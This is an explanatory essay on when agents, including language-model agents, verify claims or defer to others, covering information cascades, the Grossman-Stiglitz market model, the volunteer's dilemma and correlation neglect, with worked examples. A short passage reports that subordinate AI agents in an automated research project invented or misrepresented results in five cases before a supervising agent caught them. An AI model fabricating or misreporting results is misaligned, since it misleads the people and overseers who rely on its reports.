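# Verifying or deferring among many AI agents, and the accuracy of what they share

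## The choice between verifying and deferring

An agent that meets a claim can check it or take someone else's word for it. Checking takes time, money or computation. Taking someone's word takes little of these, and it works well as long as somebody has checked. Economists study this trade-off in traders, who can pay for research or simply read the market price, and biologists study it in animals that can search for food or follow others that have found some. It now arises among AI systems too, because programs built on language models have begun to read and reuse one another's findings. Whether each program should check depends on how many of the others do, and so does the accuracy of what they share.

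Suppose a hundred AI research agents share a database of results, and each finds the same entry, which reports that a certain way of prompting a model raises its score on a mathematics test. Each agent can rerun the analysis or simply cite the entry. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) describes a similar database, a preprint server where automated laboratories upload their reports and search those of others. One laboratory wrote forty papers in a row, reading five from the server before each, and the best technique it found raised a small model's score on the MATH-500 test from 70.2% to 78.2%. Three laboratories working in parallel made progress faster, but at a higher computing cost. The server ranks papers by how closely their text matches a query, so a high rank indicates that a paper is relevant, but not whether its result holds.

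An agent is any person, program or AI system that must decide what to believe or do, and an AI agent is one built on a language model that acts through tools or messages. An agent verifies when it tests a claim against its own evidence, which takes time or other resources. It defers when it adopts another agent's output or choice without testing it. The share of verifiers is the fraction of agents that verify or, when each agent makes many decisions, the fraction of decisions in which it verifies. A private signal is evidence that one agent has and others cannot see directly, such as a rerun's log that only that agent has opened.

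Verifying does not guarantee the right answer. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which presents an AI system for working scientists, tests "audit agents" that check research claims. The researchers took 50 claims from each of three automated research systems, altered 25 of each 50 to inflate the results, and gave the auditors the systems' records. Auditors running on GPT-5.6-Sol missed some of the errors even though they had the records. They did better when the relevant evidence was easier to find, so the work needed to verify a claim depends partly on how the record was kept.

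An agent that reruns the analysis and posts the result also helps everyone who reads the entry later. It has no reason to count this benefit when deciding whether the rerun is worth doing, and economists call such an uncounted benefit an information externality. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes a harmful counterpart, the information cascade, in which a run of agents act regardless of their own signals and so give their successors nothing new to learn from. The effect can compound among AI agents because they will write much of the material they later learn from (*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, 2026). An error that one agent misses may then end up in another's source material.

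### Why neither extreme need last

In an example with invented numbers, the database entry is right with probability 0.8. An agent that acts on the entry when it is wrong loses 10 units. A rerun uses 1 unit and always gives the correct answer. The agents must all decide at the same time whether to rerun, and everyone sees the result before acting.

If no agent verifies, each has a one-in-five chance of losing 10 units, an expected loss of 2. Any single agent would do better to rerun the work, which limits its loss to 1. If every agent verifies, each loses 1, and any single agent could lose nothing by skipping the rerun and reading the other ninety-nine results. Neither state is a Nash equilibrium, which *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) defines as a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to those of the others.

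If verifying cost 3 units, no agent would verify, and it would be stable for all of them to defer. If the agents could not see one another's results, it would be stable for all of them to verify.

With the original numbers, there is an equilibrium between everyone verifying and nobody verifying. A rerun takes 1 unit and saves 2 units if none of the other ninety-nine agents verifies, but nothing otherwise. If the chance that none of them verifies is *h*, the expected saving is 2*h*, which equals the 1 unit used when *h* is one half. If each agent verifies with the same probability *p*, then (1 − *p*)^99 = 1/2, so *p* is about 0.7%. On average, fewer than one agent in the hundred reruns the analysis, and about half the time nobody does.

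*Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025) contains a more general version, in which agents differ in what they stand to gain from checking. Each finding reaches the other agents with probability *ρ*. If *k* is the probability that an agent would check when nobody shares anything, then with *n* agents the probability that it does check is

*p* = *k*(1 − *ρp*)^(*n* − 1),

and this equation has exactly one solution. Take a hundred agents, half of whom would check if left to themselves. When every finding gets through, the expected number of checkers falls from 50 to about 3. Even if each finding has only a one-in-ten chance of getting through, it falls to about 13.

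The reasoning so far assumes that one agent's check makes another's less valuable. *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, a 2026 model of people exposed to AI-generated errors, assumes the reverse. In this model, an agent verifies more when its neighbours do, and the most central agents in the network verify most. Agents therefore have much less incentive to free-ride. A database in which one rerun shows whether a result is correct is closer to the first assumption. The second may fit better when a check is of little use unless others also check, as when several agents each hold one step of a long argument.

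### Two readings of a mixed equilibrium

A mixed equilibrium is a state in which some agents verify, some defer, and none would gain by switching. On one reading, every agent chooses at random, as if rolling a die weighted at 0.7%. Randomising can be a best reply only if both options give the agent the same expected payoff. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) prove this in *Lecture 14*, a set of Princeton course notes. If one option did worse, the agent could raise its expected payoff by choosing the other more often, so the original mixture would not be a best reply.

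Indifference also makes this reading awkward, because an agent that does equally well either way has no reason to choose the odds that keep everyone else indifferent. John Harsanyi, one of the speakers recorded by Kuhn and colleagues, called such equilibria potentially unstable for that reason. His remedy was to suppose that payoffs fluctuate slightly at random. Each agent then has a definite best choice at any moment, and its behaviour looks random only to an outsider who cannot see the fluctuations. The checkers in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* behave much like this, since each inspects when its own cost of doing so falls below a cutoff.

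A mixed equilibrium can also describe a population in which no agent randomises, but some always verify and the rest always defer. Nash sketched this "mass-action" interpretation in his doctoral thesis. It doesn't require participants to understand the game, only to gather experience of which option does better. In a very large population, one agent's switch hardly changes the share of verifiers, so both types must have the same payoff at equilibrium. Otherwise agents would switch to the type that did better.

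No split of a hundred agents into those that verify and those that defer contains 0.7 of a verifier. The nearest split has one agent verifying and ninety-nine deferring. This is also an equilibrium, but a lopsided one. The verifier gives up 1 to verify and would lose 2 by stopping, while the others give up nothing. *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability* (2011) proves a related result for randomly matched players: in finite populations, some mixed equilibria have no corresponding split.

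Agents may also never reach the equilibrium. Jörgen Weibull considered populations that learn only by imitating strategies already in use. If all of them start out deferring, they will always defer, no matter how much they would gain by verifying. Copies of a single language model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so they may all verify or all defer unless something in their instructions or history sets them apart. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name.

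### Grossman and Stiglitz on markets

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980), the classic statement of the argument, models traders who choose between a safe asset and a risky one that returns *u* = *θ* + *ε*. A trader can pay *c* to learn *θ*, but nobody can learn *ε*. Informed traders buy when *θ* is high, which pushes the price up, so uninformed traders can infer something about *θ* from the price alone. Paying to learn *θ* is a form of verifying, and inferring it from the price is a form of deferring.

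The inference is imperfect because the supply of the asset also varies at random, and an uninformed trader cannot tell a price that good news has raised from one that scarcity has raised. As more traders become informed, the advantage of being informed shrinks. The price gives more away, and there are fewer uninformed traders to profit from. When some traders pay and others do not, the two groups must have equal expected utility. In the case that Grossman and Stiglitz solve in full, this comes down to

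Var(*u* | price) / Var(*u* | *θ*) = e^(2*ac*),

where *a* measures the traders' aversion to risk. The left side compares the uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen only the price with the uncertainty that remains for someone who has paid. Equilibrium holds that gap at exactly the size that justifies the cost. If information is cheap enough everyone buys it, and if it is dear enough nobody does.

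Without noise in supply, the price reveals *θ* completely, and every informed trader reasons that it could stop paying for information and do as well. But if all of them stop, the price reveals nothing, and someone gains by paying again unless the cost is too high. No equilibrium exists in that case. For anyone to go on verifying, something has to prevent others from getting the full benefit without verifying themselves. Random supply does this in the market, as does the chance that nobody has rerun the analysis in the database example.

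### Share, accuracy and payoff

It is tempting to treat a high share of verifiers, an accurate population and a well-off population as one and the same. The share counts who checks. Accuracy is how often the average agent ends up with the right belief. Payoff is what the average agent has left once it has borne the costs of checking and of error. The database example, with its invented numbers, gives these values:

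| Arrangement | Share of verifiers | Accuracy | Average loss per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defer | 0% | 80% | 2 units |
| All verify | 100% | 100% | 1 unit |
| Each verifies with the equilibrium probability | 0.7% | 90% | 1 unit |
| One agent always verifies, the rest defer | 1% | 100% | 0.01 units |

When agents move from universal verifying to the randomised equilibrium, the share that verify falls almost to zero and accuracy drops by ten points, but the average loss does not change because the added errors offset the savings on reruns. Biologists know a version of this as Rogers' paradox. At equilibrium, a population whose members can copy each other with little effort does no better on average than one in which everyone learns individually. The last row of the table has almost the same share as the row above it but a hundredth of the loss, because at least one agent is certain to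 check. The hard part is deciding which agent checks, since each does better if another does it.

The market model has other cases in which the share of traders who verify and the accuracy of the price do not rise together. Grossman and Stiglitz find that when supply becomes noisier, more traders pay for information, and the price ends up exactly as informative as before. This happens because noise does not appear in the equation, so the share of informed traders has to rise until the old gap returns. As the information on sale approaches perfection, the price comes to reveal everything while the share of traders who buy the information falls towards zero. In that case, a low share of verifiers does not mean the price is inaccurate. Grossman and Stiglitz leave open whether more informative prices make traders as a group better off.

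For AI agents, the cost is usually measured in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) compared populations of agents that could copy one another's written procedures with populations that could not. Agents running on GPT-OSS-120B used about a third fewer tokens for learning when they could copy. At equal total cost, their accuracy was only 0.14 percentage points higher than that of agents that could not copy, with a standard error of 0.35, which is no detectable difference.

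### What different kinds of evidence can contribute

The equilibrium share can be known exactly only in mathematical models, where the modeller sets the costs and payoffs. These models show what follows from their assumptions, but experiments are needed to find out whether real agents weigh a rerun against the risk of error in a similar way. In experiments with people, researchers can give each participant a private signal of known quality, charge for further evidence, and record who buys it. Bikhchandani and colleagues point to tests of cascade theory in the laboratory, in field experiments and in archival data. Such work can show where human behaviour departs from the mathematical models, but language models may not depart from them in the same places.

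Experiments on AI agents allow tighter control, because a researcher can run the same population again with copying switched off and count every token it spends. But the results are specific to the models and prompts tested. Jha and colleagues used three models in one setting and two in another, and never mixed models within a population. They also always listed an agent's peers in the same order, so they cannot distinguish a preference for certain peers from a tendency to pick names near the top of the list.

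Agents observed doing real work often verify because someone told them to. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the researchers searched the logs of an automated research project and found five cases in which subordinate agents had invented or misrepresented results. The agent in charge had caught all five, and none reached the final draft. But it had been specifically instructed to double-check its subordinates' work, so the logs cannot show whether it would have verified anything by choice.

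## Information cascades when private information is free

In the database example, agents skipped the rerun because it used resources and another agent might do it instead. The same problem can arise even when evidence is free and every agent already has some. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) both show how. In both models, agents that reason without error come to ignore their own evidence, and all later agents may then make the wrong choice.

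### The first three agents

The simplest version, from Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, has two possible states of the world. Suppose a database entry is equally likely, at the start, to be right or wrong. Agents meet the entry one at a time, in a known order, and each adopts or rejects it. Before choosing, each agent receives a private signal that points to the truth with probability *p*, which is more than one half. Errors in the signals are independent. Each agent sees every earlier choice but not the signals behind it, and gains only from being right itself.

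By Bayes' rule, a favourable signal multiplies the odds that the entry is right by *p*/(1 − *p*), and an unfavourable one divides them by the same amount. Opposite signals cancel, so only the difference between the number of favourable and unfavourable signals matters. With *p* = 0.7, one more favourable signal than unfavourable gives odds of 7 to 3.

The first agent has only its own signal, so it follows that signal. The second can infer the first agent's signal from its choice. If its own signal agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, the two signals cancel, the odds are even again, and the agent needs a rule for ties. Banerjee assumes that an indifferent agent follows its own signal, so the second agent's choice also reveals its signal.

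If the first two agents both adopted, the third knows of two favourable signals. An unfavourable signal of its own cancels only one of them, which leaves odds of 7 to 3 in favour, so it adopts whatever its signal, and an information cascade has begun. The fourth agent learns nothing from the third's choice and faces the same problem the third did, as does every agent after it. If the first two chose differently, their signals cancel and the third decides as if it were first. A cascade therefore begins as soon as one option leads by two choices. *Social Learning of Ranking (2026)*, which applies the same reasoning to agents that rank pairs of options, notes that the number of informative choices stops growing at this point, even though agents continue to observe new ones.

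Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch have indifferent agents toss a coin instead. A second adoption is then weaker evidence, because the agent may have had an unfavourable signal and tossed the coin. After two adoptions, the third agent still adopts even if its own signal is unfavourable. With *p* = 0.7, two adoptions give odds of about 3.05 to 1 in favour of adopting, and an unfavourable signal lowers them to about 1.3 to 1.

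Banerjee's best-known example shows how much evidence a group can fail to use. A hundred people choose in turn between two restaurants, and everyone starts out thinking it 51% likely that A is better. Ninety-nine of them have signals that favour B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, so the slight initial leaning towards A decides the second person's choice, and all hundred go to A. If the second person had followed their own signal, the third would have chosen B and so would everyone after. Banerjee calls the harm that the second person's decision does to later choosers the "herd externality".

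### How often the cascade is right

Take the agents two at a time. If ties go to an agent's own signal, a pair starts a cascade when its two signals agree. Both are right with probability *p*² and both are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)². A pair that disagrees leaves the next pair where it began, so it drops out of the calculation:

P(cascade is right) = *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

With *p* = 0.7 this is 0.49/0.58, or about 0.84.

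With coin tosses, a pair chooses correctly if the first signal is right and the second agent either has a right signal or has a wrong one and a lucky toss. That happens with probability *p*(1 + *p*)/2. Both choose wrongly with probability (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives

P(cascade is right) = *p*(1 + *p*) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²)),

which is about 0.75 when *p* = 0.7. The coin sometimes hides the second agent's signal, so cascades start sooner and on less evidence. The first pair starts one 79% of the time, against 58% under the other rule.

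A majority vote among agents that cannot see one another uses every signal. With *p* = 0.7, the comparison is as follows:

| How the choice comes about | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|
| One agent's own signal | 70% |
| Cascade, ties broken by a coin | 75% |
| Majority of 3 independent signals | 78% |
| Majority of 5 independent signals | 84% |
| Cascade, ties go to own signal | 84% |
| Majority of 7 independent signals | 87% |
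| Majority of 21 independent signals | 97% |
| Majority of 101 independent signals | over 99.99% |

So an endless line of agents that watch each other does about as well as five voters if agents follow their own signal when the evidence is tied, and worse than three if they toss a coin. In their later survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues find that a cascade always achieves less than half of the possible improvement over a single signal. That limit depends on agents breaking ties by coin toss. At *p* = 0.7, the share is 18% with coin tosses and 48% when agents follow their own signal, and with more accurate signals the latter share rises above half.

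The order of the signals can also decide the outcome. If two favourable signals come first and a hundred unfavourable ones follow, everyone adopts.

Better evidence can make agents' choices less accurate. Suppose the first agent's signal is very slightly more accurate than everyone else's, and everyone knows it. The second agent and all later ones then defer to the first, so the whole population relies on one signal that is right about 70% of the time. A public announcement of the same quality, made before anyone has chosen, has the same effect. Sato and Shimizu (2026), in *Value of Information in Social Learning*, prove that when everyone's signals improve together in the simple model, with two possible signals and two options, the improvement almost never leaves any agent worse off. They also show that this result does not hold in general, because improved signals may change early choices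 in a way that reveals less to later agents.

### When agents learn the truth

A signal that is right 70% of the time shifts the odds by at most a factor of 7/3, so a few earlier choices can outweigh it. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, showed that herds on the wrong choice can arise if and only if private signals have such a limit on their strength. Economists call signals "bounded" if they have a limit and "unbounded" if they don't.

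Suppose that each agent's signal is a number *s* between 0 and 1, with density 1/2 + *s* if the entry is right and 3/2 − *s* if it is wrong. A signal of 1 favours the entry being right by 3 to 1, and a signal of 0 favours its being wrong by the same odds. Once earlier choices have pushed the odds past 3 to 1 in either direction, no signal can reverse them. If the densities are 2*s* and 2 − 2*s* instead, a signal close enough to 0 or 1 can overturn any odds short of certainty.

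Unbounded signals lead to the truth because the public odds cannot settle anywhere else. If the odds settled short of certainty, some agents would still receive signals strong enough to make them dissent, at a roughly steady rate that depended on whether the entry was right. Observers would keep learning from agents' choices and move towards certainty, so the odds would not have settled. With some bounded signals, by contrast, the public odds approach the limit without reaching it. Agents always have some chance of dissenting, but that chance shrinks, and from some point on they all make the same choice, which can be wrong.

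The distinction between bounded and unbounded signals matters less in practice than in theory. As Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey, no data could distinguish a signal that is very rarely decisive from one that never is. Even with unbounded signals, the expected wait for a correct herd can be infinite. If signals cost anything, agents eventually stop acquiring them.

The clean result also depends on having two states and one shared goal. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* shows that with more than two states, whether agents learn depends on their preferences as well as their signals. In Smith and Sørensen (2000), the published version of their paper, agents may want different things. Observers can then reach a point where no one can draw a firm conclusion from past choices, and agents of each type keep splitting between the two options forever.

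Finer choices also help because they reveal more of what an agent believes. An agent that can report any probability between 0 and 1 can reveal the full strength of its evidence, whereas one that can only adopt or reject reveals little of it. But a continuum of choices is not enough by itself. In Banerjee's model, agents pick a point on a line and gain only if they hit the correct point exactly, so they gain nothing by moving their choice slightly towards their own signal.

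Adding just a few options can backfire. In an example from the survey, agents choose a number as close as possible to the truth, which is 0 or 1, and lose the square of the distance. With *p* = 0.7 and only 0 and 1 to choose from, the first agent follows its signal and expects to lose 0.3. If 1/2 is also an option, the agent picks it whatever its signal, because it then loses only 0.25. Its choice reveals nothing about its signal, so everyone after it picks 1/2 too. Five evenly spaced options reduce the typical error from 0.5 to less than 0.2. But when signals are right only 51% of the time, forty-nine options are no better than three.

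### Why cascades are fragile

The thousandth agent in a cascade has no more reason for confidence than the third. Both know that the earlier choices reflect a lead of only about two signals, because every agent after that imitated the others. A small amount of public evidence can therefore restart learning. With *p* = 0.7 and ties settled by coin toss, an agent with a contrary signal still puts the odds at 1.3 to 1 that the cascade is right. A public report that points the other way and is right 57% of the time reverses those odds, so the agent acts on its own signal. If tied agents follow their own signal instead of tossing a coin, the report must be as accurate as one private signal.

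Such a report is useful even if it does not reverse the cascade, because it makes the next choices informative, and the population may return to the same choice with better evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) calculated the effect of occasional public signals on a line of a thousand agents whose own signals are right 75% of the time. Without public signals, the cascade is correct 81% of the time. An average of one public signal per thousand agents raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. They also proved that once a cascade has begun, public evidence benefits every later agent. Public evidence can do harm only if it is weak and released before the cascade begins.

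This argument assumes that agents can see when the cascade began. *Informative Imitation (2026)* studies agents who see only a few predecessors and cannot tell how long a herd has lasted. In that model, a herd is more informative when agents with no signal of their own are more likely to join it. A more informative herd is more attractive to join, so otherwise identical populations can settle into different equilibria.

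### A minority that never looks

Public evidence can also come from agents that ignore everyone else. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) adds "revealers" to the model, who always follow their own signals. Nobody can tell which agents are revealers, but observers who know how common they are can tell a wrong cascade from a right one by counting dissenters. With *p* = 0.7, about 70% of revealers dissent from a wrong cascade and only about 30% from a right one.

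Each revealer is wrong 30% of the time, so if their share stays constant, the average error rate can never fall to zero. If their share falls too fast, they run out before they have corrected a wrong cascade. Peres and colleagues prove that the best compromise is for the agent in position *t* to be a revealer with a probability proportional to 1/*t*, so that its chance of error also shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*. For *p* = 0.7, their formula makes each of the first 23 agents a revealer. The thousandth agent has about a 2.4% chance of being a revealer and about a 0.7% chance of error. On average there are about 110 revealers among the first thousand agents and 280 among the first million, so a large population needs only a tiny share of revealers.

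These calculations assume that everyone knows how common independent agents are. Bohren (2016), in *Informational herding with model misspecification*, asks what happens if they are mistaken. A fixed share of agents see earlier choices as well as their own signals, and the rest see only their own signals. Those who see earlier choices have a belief about how many others do so too, and this belief never changes. Three outcomes are possible:

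- If they judge the share roughly correctly, they eventually learn the truth.
- If they believe that far fewer agents look at others than really do, they mistake imitation for fresh evidence. They may become certain of the truth or certain of a falsehood.
- If they believe that far more agents look at others than really do, they discount agreement too heavily and overreact to dissent. Their beliefs then fluctuate for ever.

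Suppose signals are right 70% of the time and 80% of agents look at earlier choices. Under Bohren's conditions, these agents learn the truth if they estimate that share at between about 71% and 87%. If their estimate is lower, a false belief can become permanent, and if it is higher, no belief lasts.

In the extreme case, agents treat every earlier choice as independent. A false belief then sustains itself if more than half of all choices support it. Every agent that looks at others' choices supports it, as do 30% of those that do not look. If *q* is the share that look, the belief sustains itself when *q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) > 1/2, or when *q* is greater than about 29%. If fewer agents look, the independent agents make enough contrary choices to correct the error, however naively the others interpret them.

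Misjudging the share also changes the effect of public evidence. If agents judge it correctly, the timing of an announcement doesn't affect their long-run beliefs. If they overestimate how independent others are, each imitator makes them more confident, so a late correction has to be stronger or more frequent than an early one. How fragile a cascade is therefore depends on whether agents recognise imitation.

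### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect means treating several reports as independent when they come from the same source. *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) studies its most extreme form, in which everyone looks at earlier choices but assumes that nobody else did. If a hundred people in a row have gone to the same restaurant, a rational observer counts about two signals in its favour, but a naive one counts a hundred.

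They test this error where conditions for learning are otherwise ideal. Signals are unbounded, and each agent reports a precise probability. A rational agent combines its own signal with only the latest report, which already contains all the earlier evidence. A naive agent adds all the earlier reports to its own signal. The second report includes the first signal, so the third agent counts that signal twice. The fourth counts it four times, and the tenth 256 times. The first signal ends up with about half of the total weight, the second with about a quarter, and so on.

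If the first few signals mislead naive agents, even unlimited later evidence may not correct the error. In Eyster and Rabin's simulations, naive agents became certain of a falsehood about 11% of the time. Rational agents in the same setting always learn the truth eventually. By the tenth agent, only 0.2% of them gave the truth a probability of 5% or less.

The two kinds of failure also differ in how confident the agents are. Agents in a rational cascade are often wrong, but their confidence matches their accuracy. At *p* = 0.7, when agents break ties by following their own signals, they are 84% sure and right 84% of the time. Eyster and Rabin prove that when two states start out equally likely, rational agents can be 99% sure of the wrong one at most about 1% of the time, whatever they have observed. This limit doesn't apply to naive agents, who can do worse after observing others than they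 would by guessing. In one variant, three agents who take turns for ever, each receiving a new signal every turn, may settle on a falsehood even though any of them could learn the truth alone.

Eyster and Rabin present this as a deliberate simplification, since real agents probably account for some imitation by others. Milder mistakes can be harmless. In a model by Guarino and Jehiel that Bohren describes, agents also give early signals too much weight, but the excess grows steadily instead of doubling each time, and they still learn the truth. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) note that full rationality requires people to imitate only a little, and often to do the opposite of what they see, and they doubt that anyone discounts a crowd so thoroughly.

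### Keeping the first agents apart

Both 1992 papers suggest hiding early choices. In Banerjee's version, the first *n* agents choose without seeing one another, and everyone after them sees all earlier choices. The first *n* agents have only their own signals, so their choices reveal those signals. Banerjee proves that with a suitable *n* and a large enough population, the fraction of agents who choose wrongly can be made as small as one likes.

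With *p* = 0.7, isolating the first 21 agents gives later agents a majority that is right 97% of the time, compared with 75% or 84% for an ordinary cascade. Average accuracy across a thousand agents is also about 97%. The isolated agents are right only 70% of the time. This is no loss for the first two, who would have done no better by looking at earlier choices. The third would have been right 78% of the time if it had looked, so it has a reason to break the rule, even though all the agents would agree to it before learning their places in line.

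Where isolation is impractical, the order of choices can partly substitute for it. If the least informed agents go first, those with better signals have more reason to use them. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues gives the example of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, whose judges voted in inverse order of seniority, as judges on some courts do today.

Isolation prevents agents from copying one another, but it does not make their evidence independent. If all 21 isolated agents had received the same signal, their unanimous vote would be right only 70% of the time.

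## One fixed claim and a cost of verifying it

Information cascades form even when gathering evidence doesn't reduce an agent's payoff. When it does, agents gather less evidence, and how much they gather depends on whether they act in turn or all at once. The claim in this section is permanently true or false, so a correct finding stays correct.

### When only the first agent pays

Suppose that each agent in the simple cascade model can choose whether to pay *c* for a private signal that is right 70% of the time. An agent gains 1 unit if it chooses correctly and nothing otherwise.

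The first agent would be right half the time by guessing and 70% of the time with a signal, so it buys one if *c* is less than 0.2. The second agent can infer that signal from the first agent's choice, so it can be right 70% of the time by copying. If it bought a signal that agreed, it would make the same choice. If it bought one that disagreed, the evidence would be tied and neither option would be better. A signal cannot improve its choice, so it will not buy one if *c* is above zero. The third agent can work this out, so it learns nothing from the second agent's choice and faces the same decision, and it and every later agent copy the first.

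Bikhchandani and colleagues use this case to show how a cost of information worsens the information externality. A million agents are right 70% of the time, as often as one agent alone. If signals were free, they would be right 75% or 84% of the time, depending on how they break ties. When signals must be bought, the agents are still better off than if each had bought its own, because they are equally accurate and only one of them has paid.

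When agents can buy as many signals as they like, the first agent verifies more thoroughly, but it is still the only one that verifies. If each signal costs 0.05, the first agent keeps buying until its signals favour one option by two, which makes it right 84% of the time. The second agent infers this lead from the first agent's choice. It then has the same evidence the first agent had when it stopped, so it buys no signals of its own.

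### How cheap verification has to be

Economists call learning complete if agents' beliefs approach certainty of the truth in the long run. Costs make this difficult because an agent that is nearly sure has little to gain by checking. If a wrong choice costs an agent *D* more than a right one, and the agent is already right with probability *μ*, even a perfect test is worth at most (1 − *μ*)*D*. *Herding with costly information* (Ali, 2018) uses this bound to prove that learning stops short of certainty if every test costs more than some fixed amount. In the database example, where an error costs 10 units and a rerun costs 1, no agent reruns the analysis once it is more than 90% sure, so some of the claims that agents have stopped checking will be false.

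Burguet and Vives (2000), in *Social learning and costly information acquisition*, let agents choose how much evidence to buy. In a simplified version of their model, each agent estimates a number and loses the square of its error. Precision is the reciprocal of the variance, so an agent that starts with public precision *τ* and buys *r* more expects a total loss of

1/(*τ* + *r*) + *C*(*r*),

where *C*(*r*) is the cost of the extra precision. The first small purchase reduces the expected error at a rate of 1/*τ*², which shrinks towards zero as public information accumulates. Agents therefore stop buying at some point unless the first small purchase is almost free. Burguet and Vives prove that public information grows without limit if and only if the marginal cost of precision is zero at zero.

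Suppose each unit of precision costs 0.01 and *τ* starts at 1. The first agent acquires 9 units, which raises *τ* to 10. Another unit would then save about 0.01, no more than it costs, so the second agent acquires none and there is again only one verifier.

If the cost is *r*² instead, every agent gathers a little evidence. Total precision then grows roughly as the cube root of 1.5*n*, where *n* is the number of agents, reaching about 11 after a thousand agents and 114 after a million. With free signals of fixed quality, it would grow in proportion to *n*. Burguet and Vives also find that agents gather less evidence than would be best for overall welfare, and that more public information may hurt agents.

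*Social Learning with Costly Search* (Mueller-Frank and Pai, 2016) models agents that learn exactly how good an option is by trying it. With two options, the first trial is free and the second has a search cost that varies between agents and is known only to the agent itself. An agent first tries the option that earlier choices favour, then tries the other if its own search cost is low enough. Late agents almost always pick the better option if and only if, for every positive amount, however small, some fraction of agents have a search cost below it. If costs have a minimum above zero, a population may settle on a fairly good option without ever trying a better one.

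Ali shows that learning can be incomplete even when signals cost almost nothing. Suppose agents can only adopt or reject, and each signal is right 70% of the time. Once the odds in favour of one option exceed 7 to 3, no such signal can change an agent's choice, so nobody buys one at any price. Complete learning requires cheap signals that can overturn any consensus.

Such tests can work even if they are rarely decisive. In one of Ali's examples, the *n*th test costs 1/*n* and usually shifts the odds by a factor of only 2, but with a probability of up to 1/*n* it shifts them by a factor of *n* − 1. Each test's strength is limited, but agents can always find a stronger test at a lower cost, so learning is complete. A quick look through an experiment's log might work this way if it usually turned up nothing and occasionally revealed a fatal error.

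Agents that report a probability need less than this, because any evidence changes their report. Their learning is complete as long as some informative test can cost next to nothing. Ali finds that the same holds in a market where each trader can only buy, sell or stay out. The price adjusts to what traders already know, so new information of any strength can change what the next trader should do.

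Free-riding only partly explains why agents stop short of certainty. Ali also considers a central planner that makes every choice and sees every signal. When every test has a minimum cost, this planner also stops short of certainty if it values the future even slightly less than the present. When weak signals are free, it does better than separate agents because it can pool signals that a cascade would hide. In Burguet and Vives's model, the precision a planner aims for rises without limit as the planner becomes more patient, but the precision that self-interested agents reach does not.

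### When agents choose at the same time

When agents decide in a fixed order, the first has to decide without help and the others can copy it. The hundred agents in the database example had to choose at the same time, so none knew whether another would verify. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses games of this kind, in which one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone.

Let there be *n* agents. Verifying costs *c*, and each agent loses *L* if nobody verifies, where *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose each agent abstains with probability *q*. An agent that verifies loses *c* for certain. An agent that abstains loses *L* only if all the others abstain too, so it expects to lose *Lq*^(*n* − 1). Agents randomise only if the two losses are equal, which gives

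*q* = (*c*/*L*)^(1/(*n* − 1)).

The chance that nobody verifies is *q*^*n*, or (*c*/*L*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)). When *c* is one tenth of *L*, groups of different sizes compare as follows:

| Number of agents | Chance that each one verifies | Expected number of verifiers | Chance that nobody verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.80 | 1% |
| 10 | 23% | 2.26 | 8% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 2.30 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.23% | 2.30 | 10% |

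As the group grows, the share of verifiers falls towards zero, but the expected number rises slightly and approaches ln(*L*/*c*), which here is the natural logarithm of 10. The chance that nobody verifies rises towards *c*/*L*. In a group of a thousand, about 2.3 agents verify on average. Nobody verifies about one time in ten, and at least two agents verify the same claim about two times in three.

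As in the database example, each agent expects to lose *c*, and Diekmann points out that it could do as well by always verifying.

If an error causes a loss of *D* and the claim has a probability *π* of being false, *L* is *πD*. The chance that a large group acts on a false claim is then about *π* × *c*/(*πD*) = *c*/*D*, which doesn't depend on *π*. This is because agents check a claim more often when it is more likely to be false, by just enough to offset the added risk. In the database example, the group's chance of acting on a false claim is about 10% whether the claim began with a 20% or a 40% chance of being false.

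One check may not be enough. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) covers groups that need at least *k* volunteers, where each volunteer bears the cost even if too few volunteer. Suppose ten agents need two verifiers, with *c* still one tenth of *L*. If no other agent verifies, one agent cannot help by verifying alone, so it is stable for nobody to verify. In another stable equilibrium, each agent verifies with a probability of about 35%, and the group has fewer than two verifiers about 9% of the time.

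A verifier may also fail to find the answer. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), when effort raises the chance of success without guaranteeing it, adding agents can make the group either more or less likely to succeed.

### Copying with errors

Agents that can buy signals and watch one another may be less accurate than agents that work alone. Bikhchandani and colleagues show how this happens when agents sometimes misread earlier choices.

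Suppose a signal costs 0.1 and is right 70% of the time. The first agent buys one. All later agents receive the same report of its choice, and the report is wrong 5% of the time. An agent that copies the report is right with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 68%. Buying a signal would raise this to 70%, but the gain of 0.02 is smaller than the cost of 0.1, so every later agent copies. These agents are less accurate than they would be alone, but they are still better off because they save the cost of the signal.

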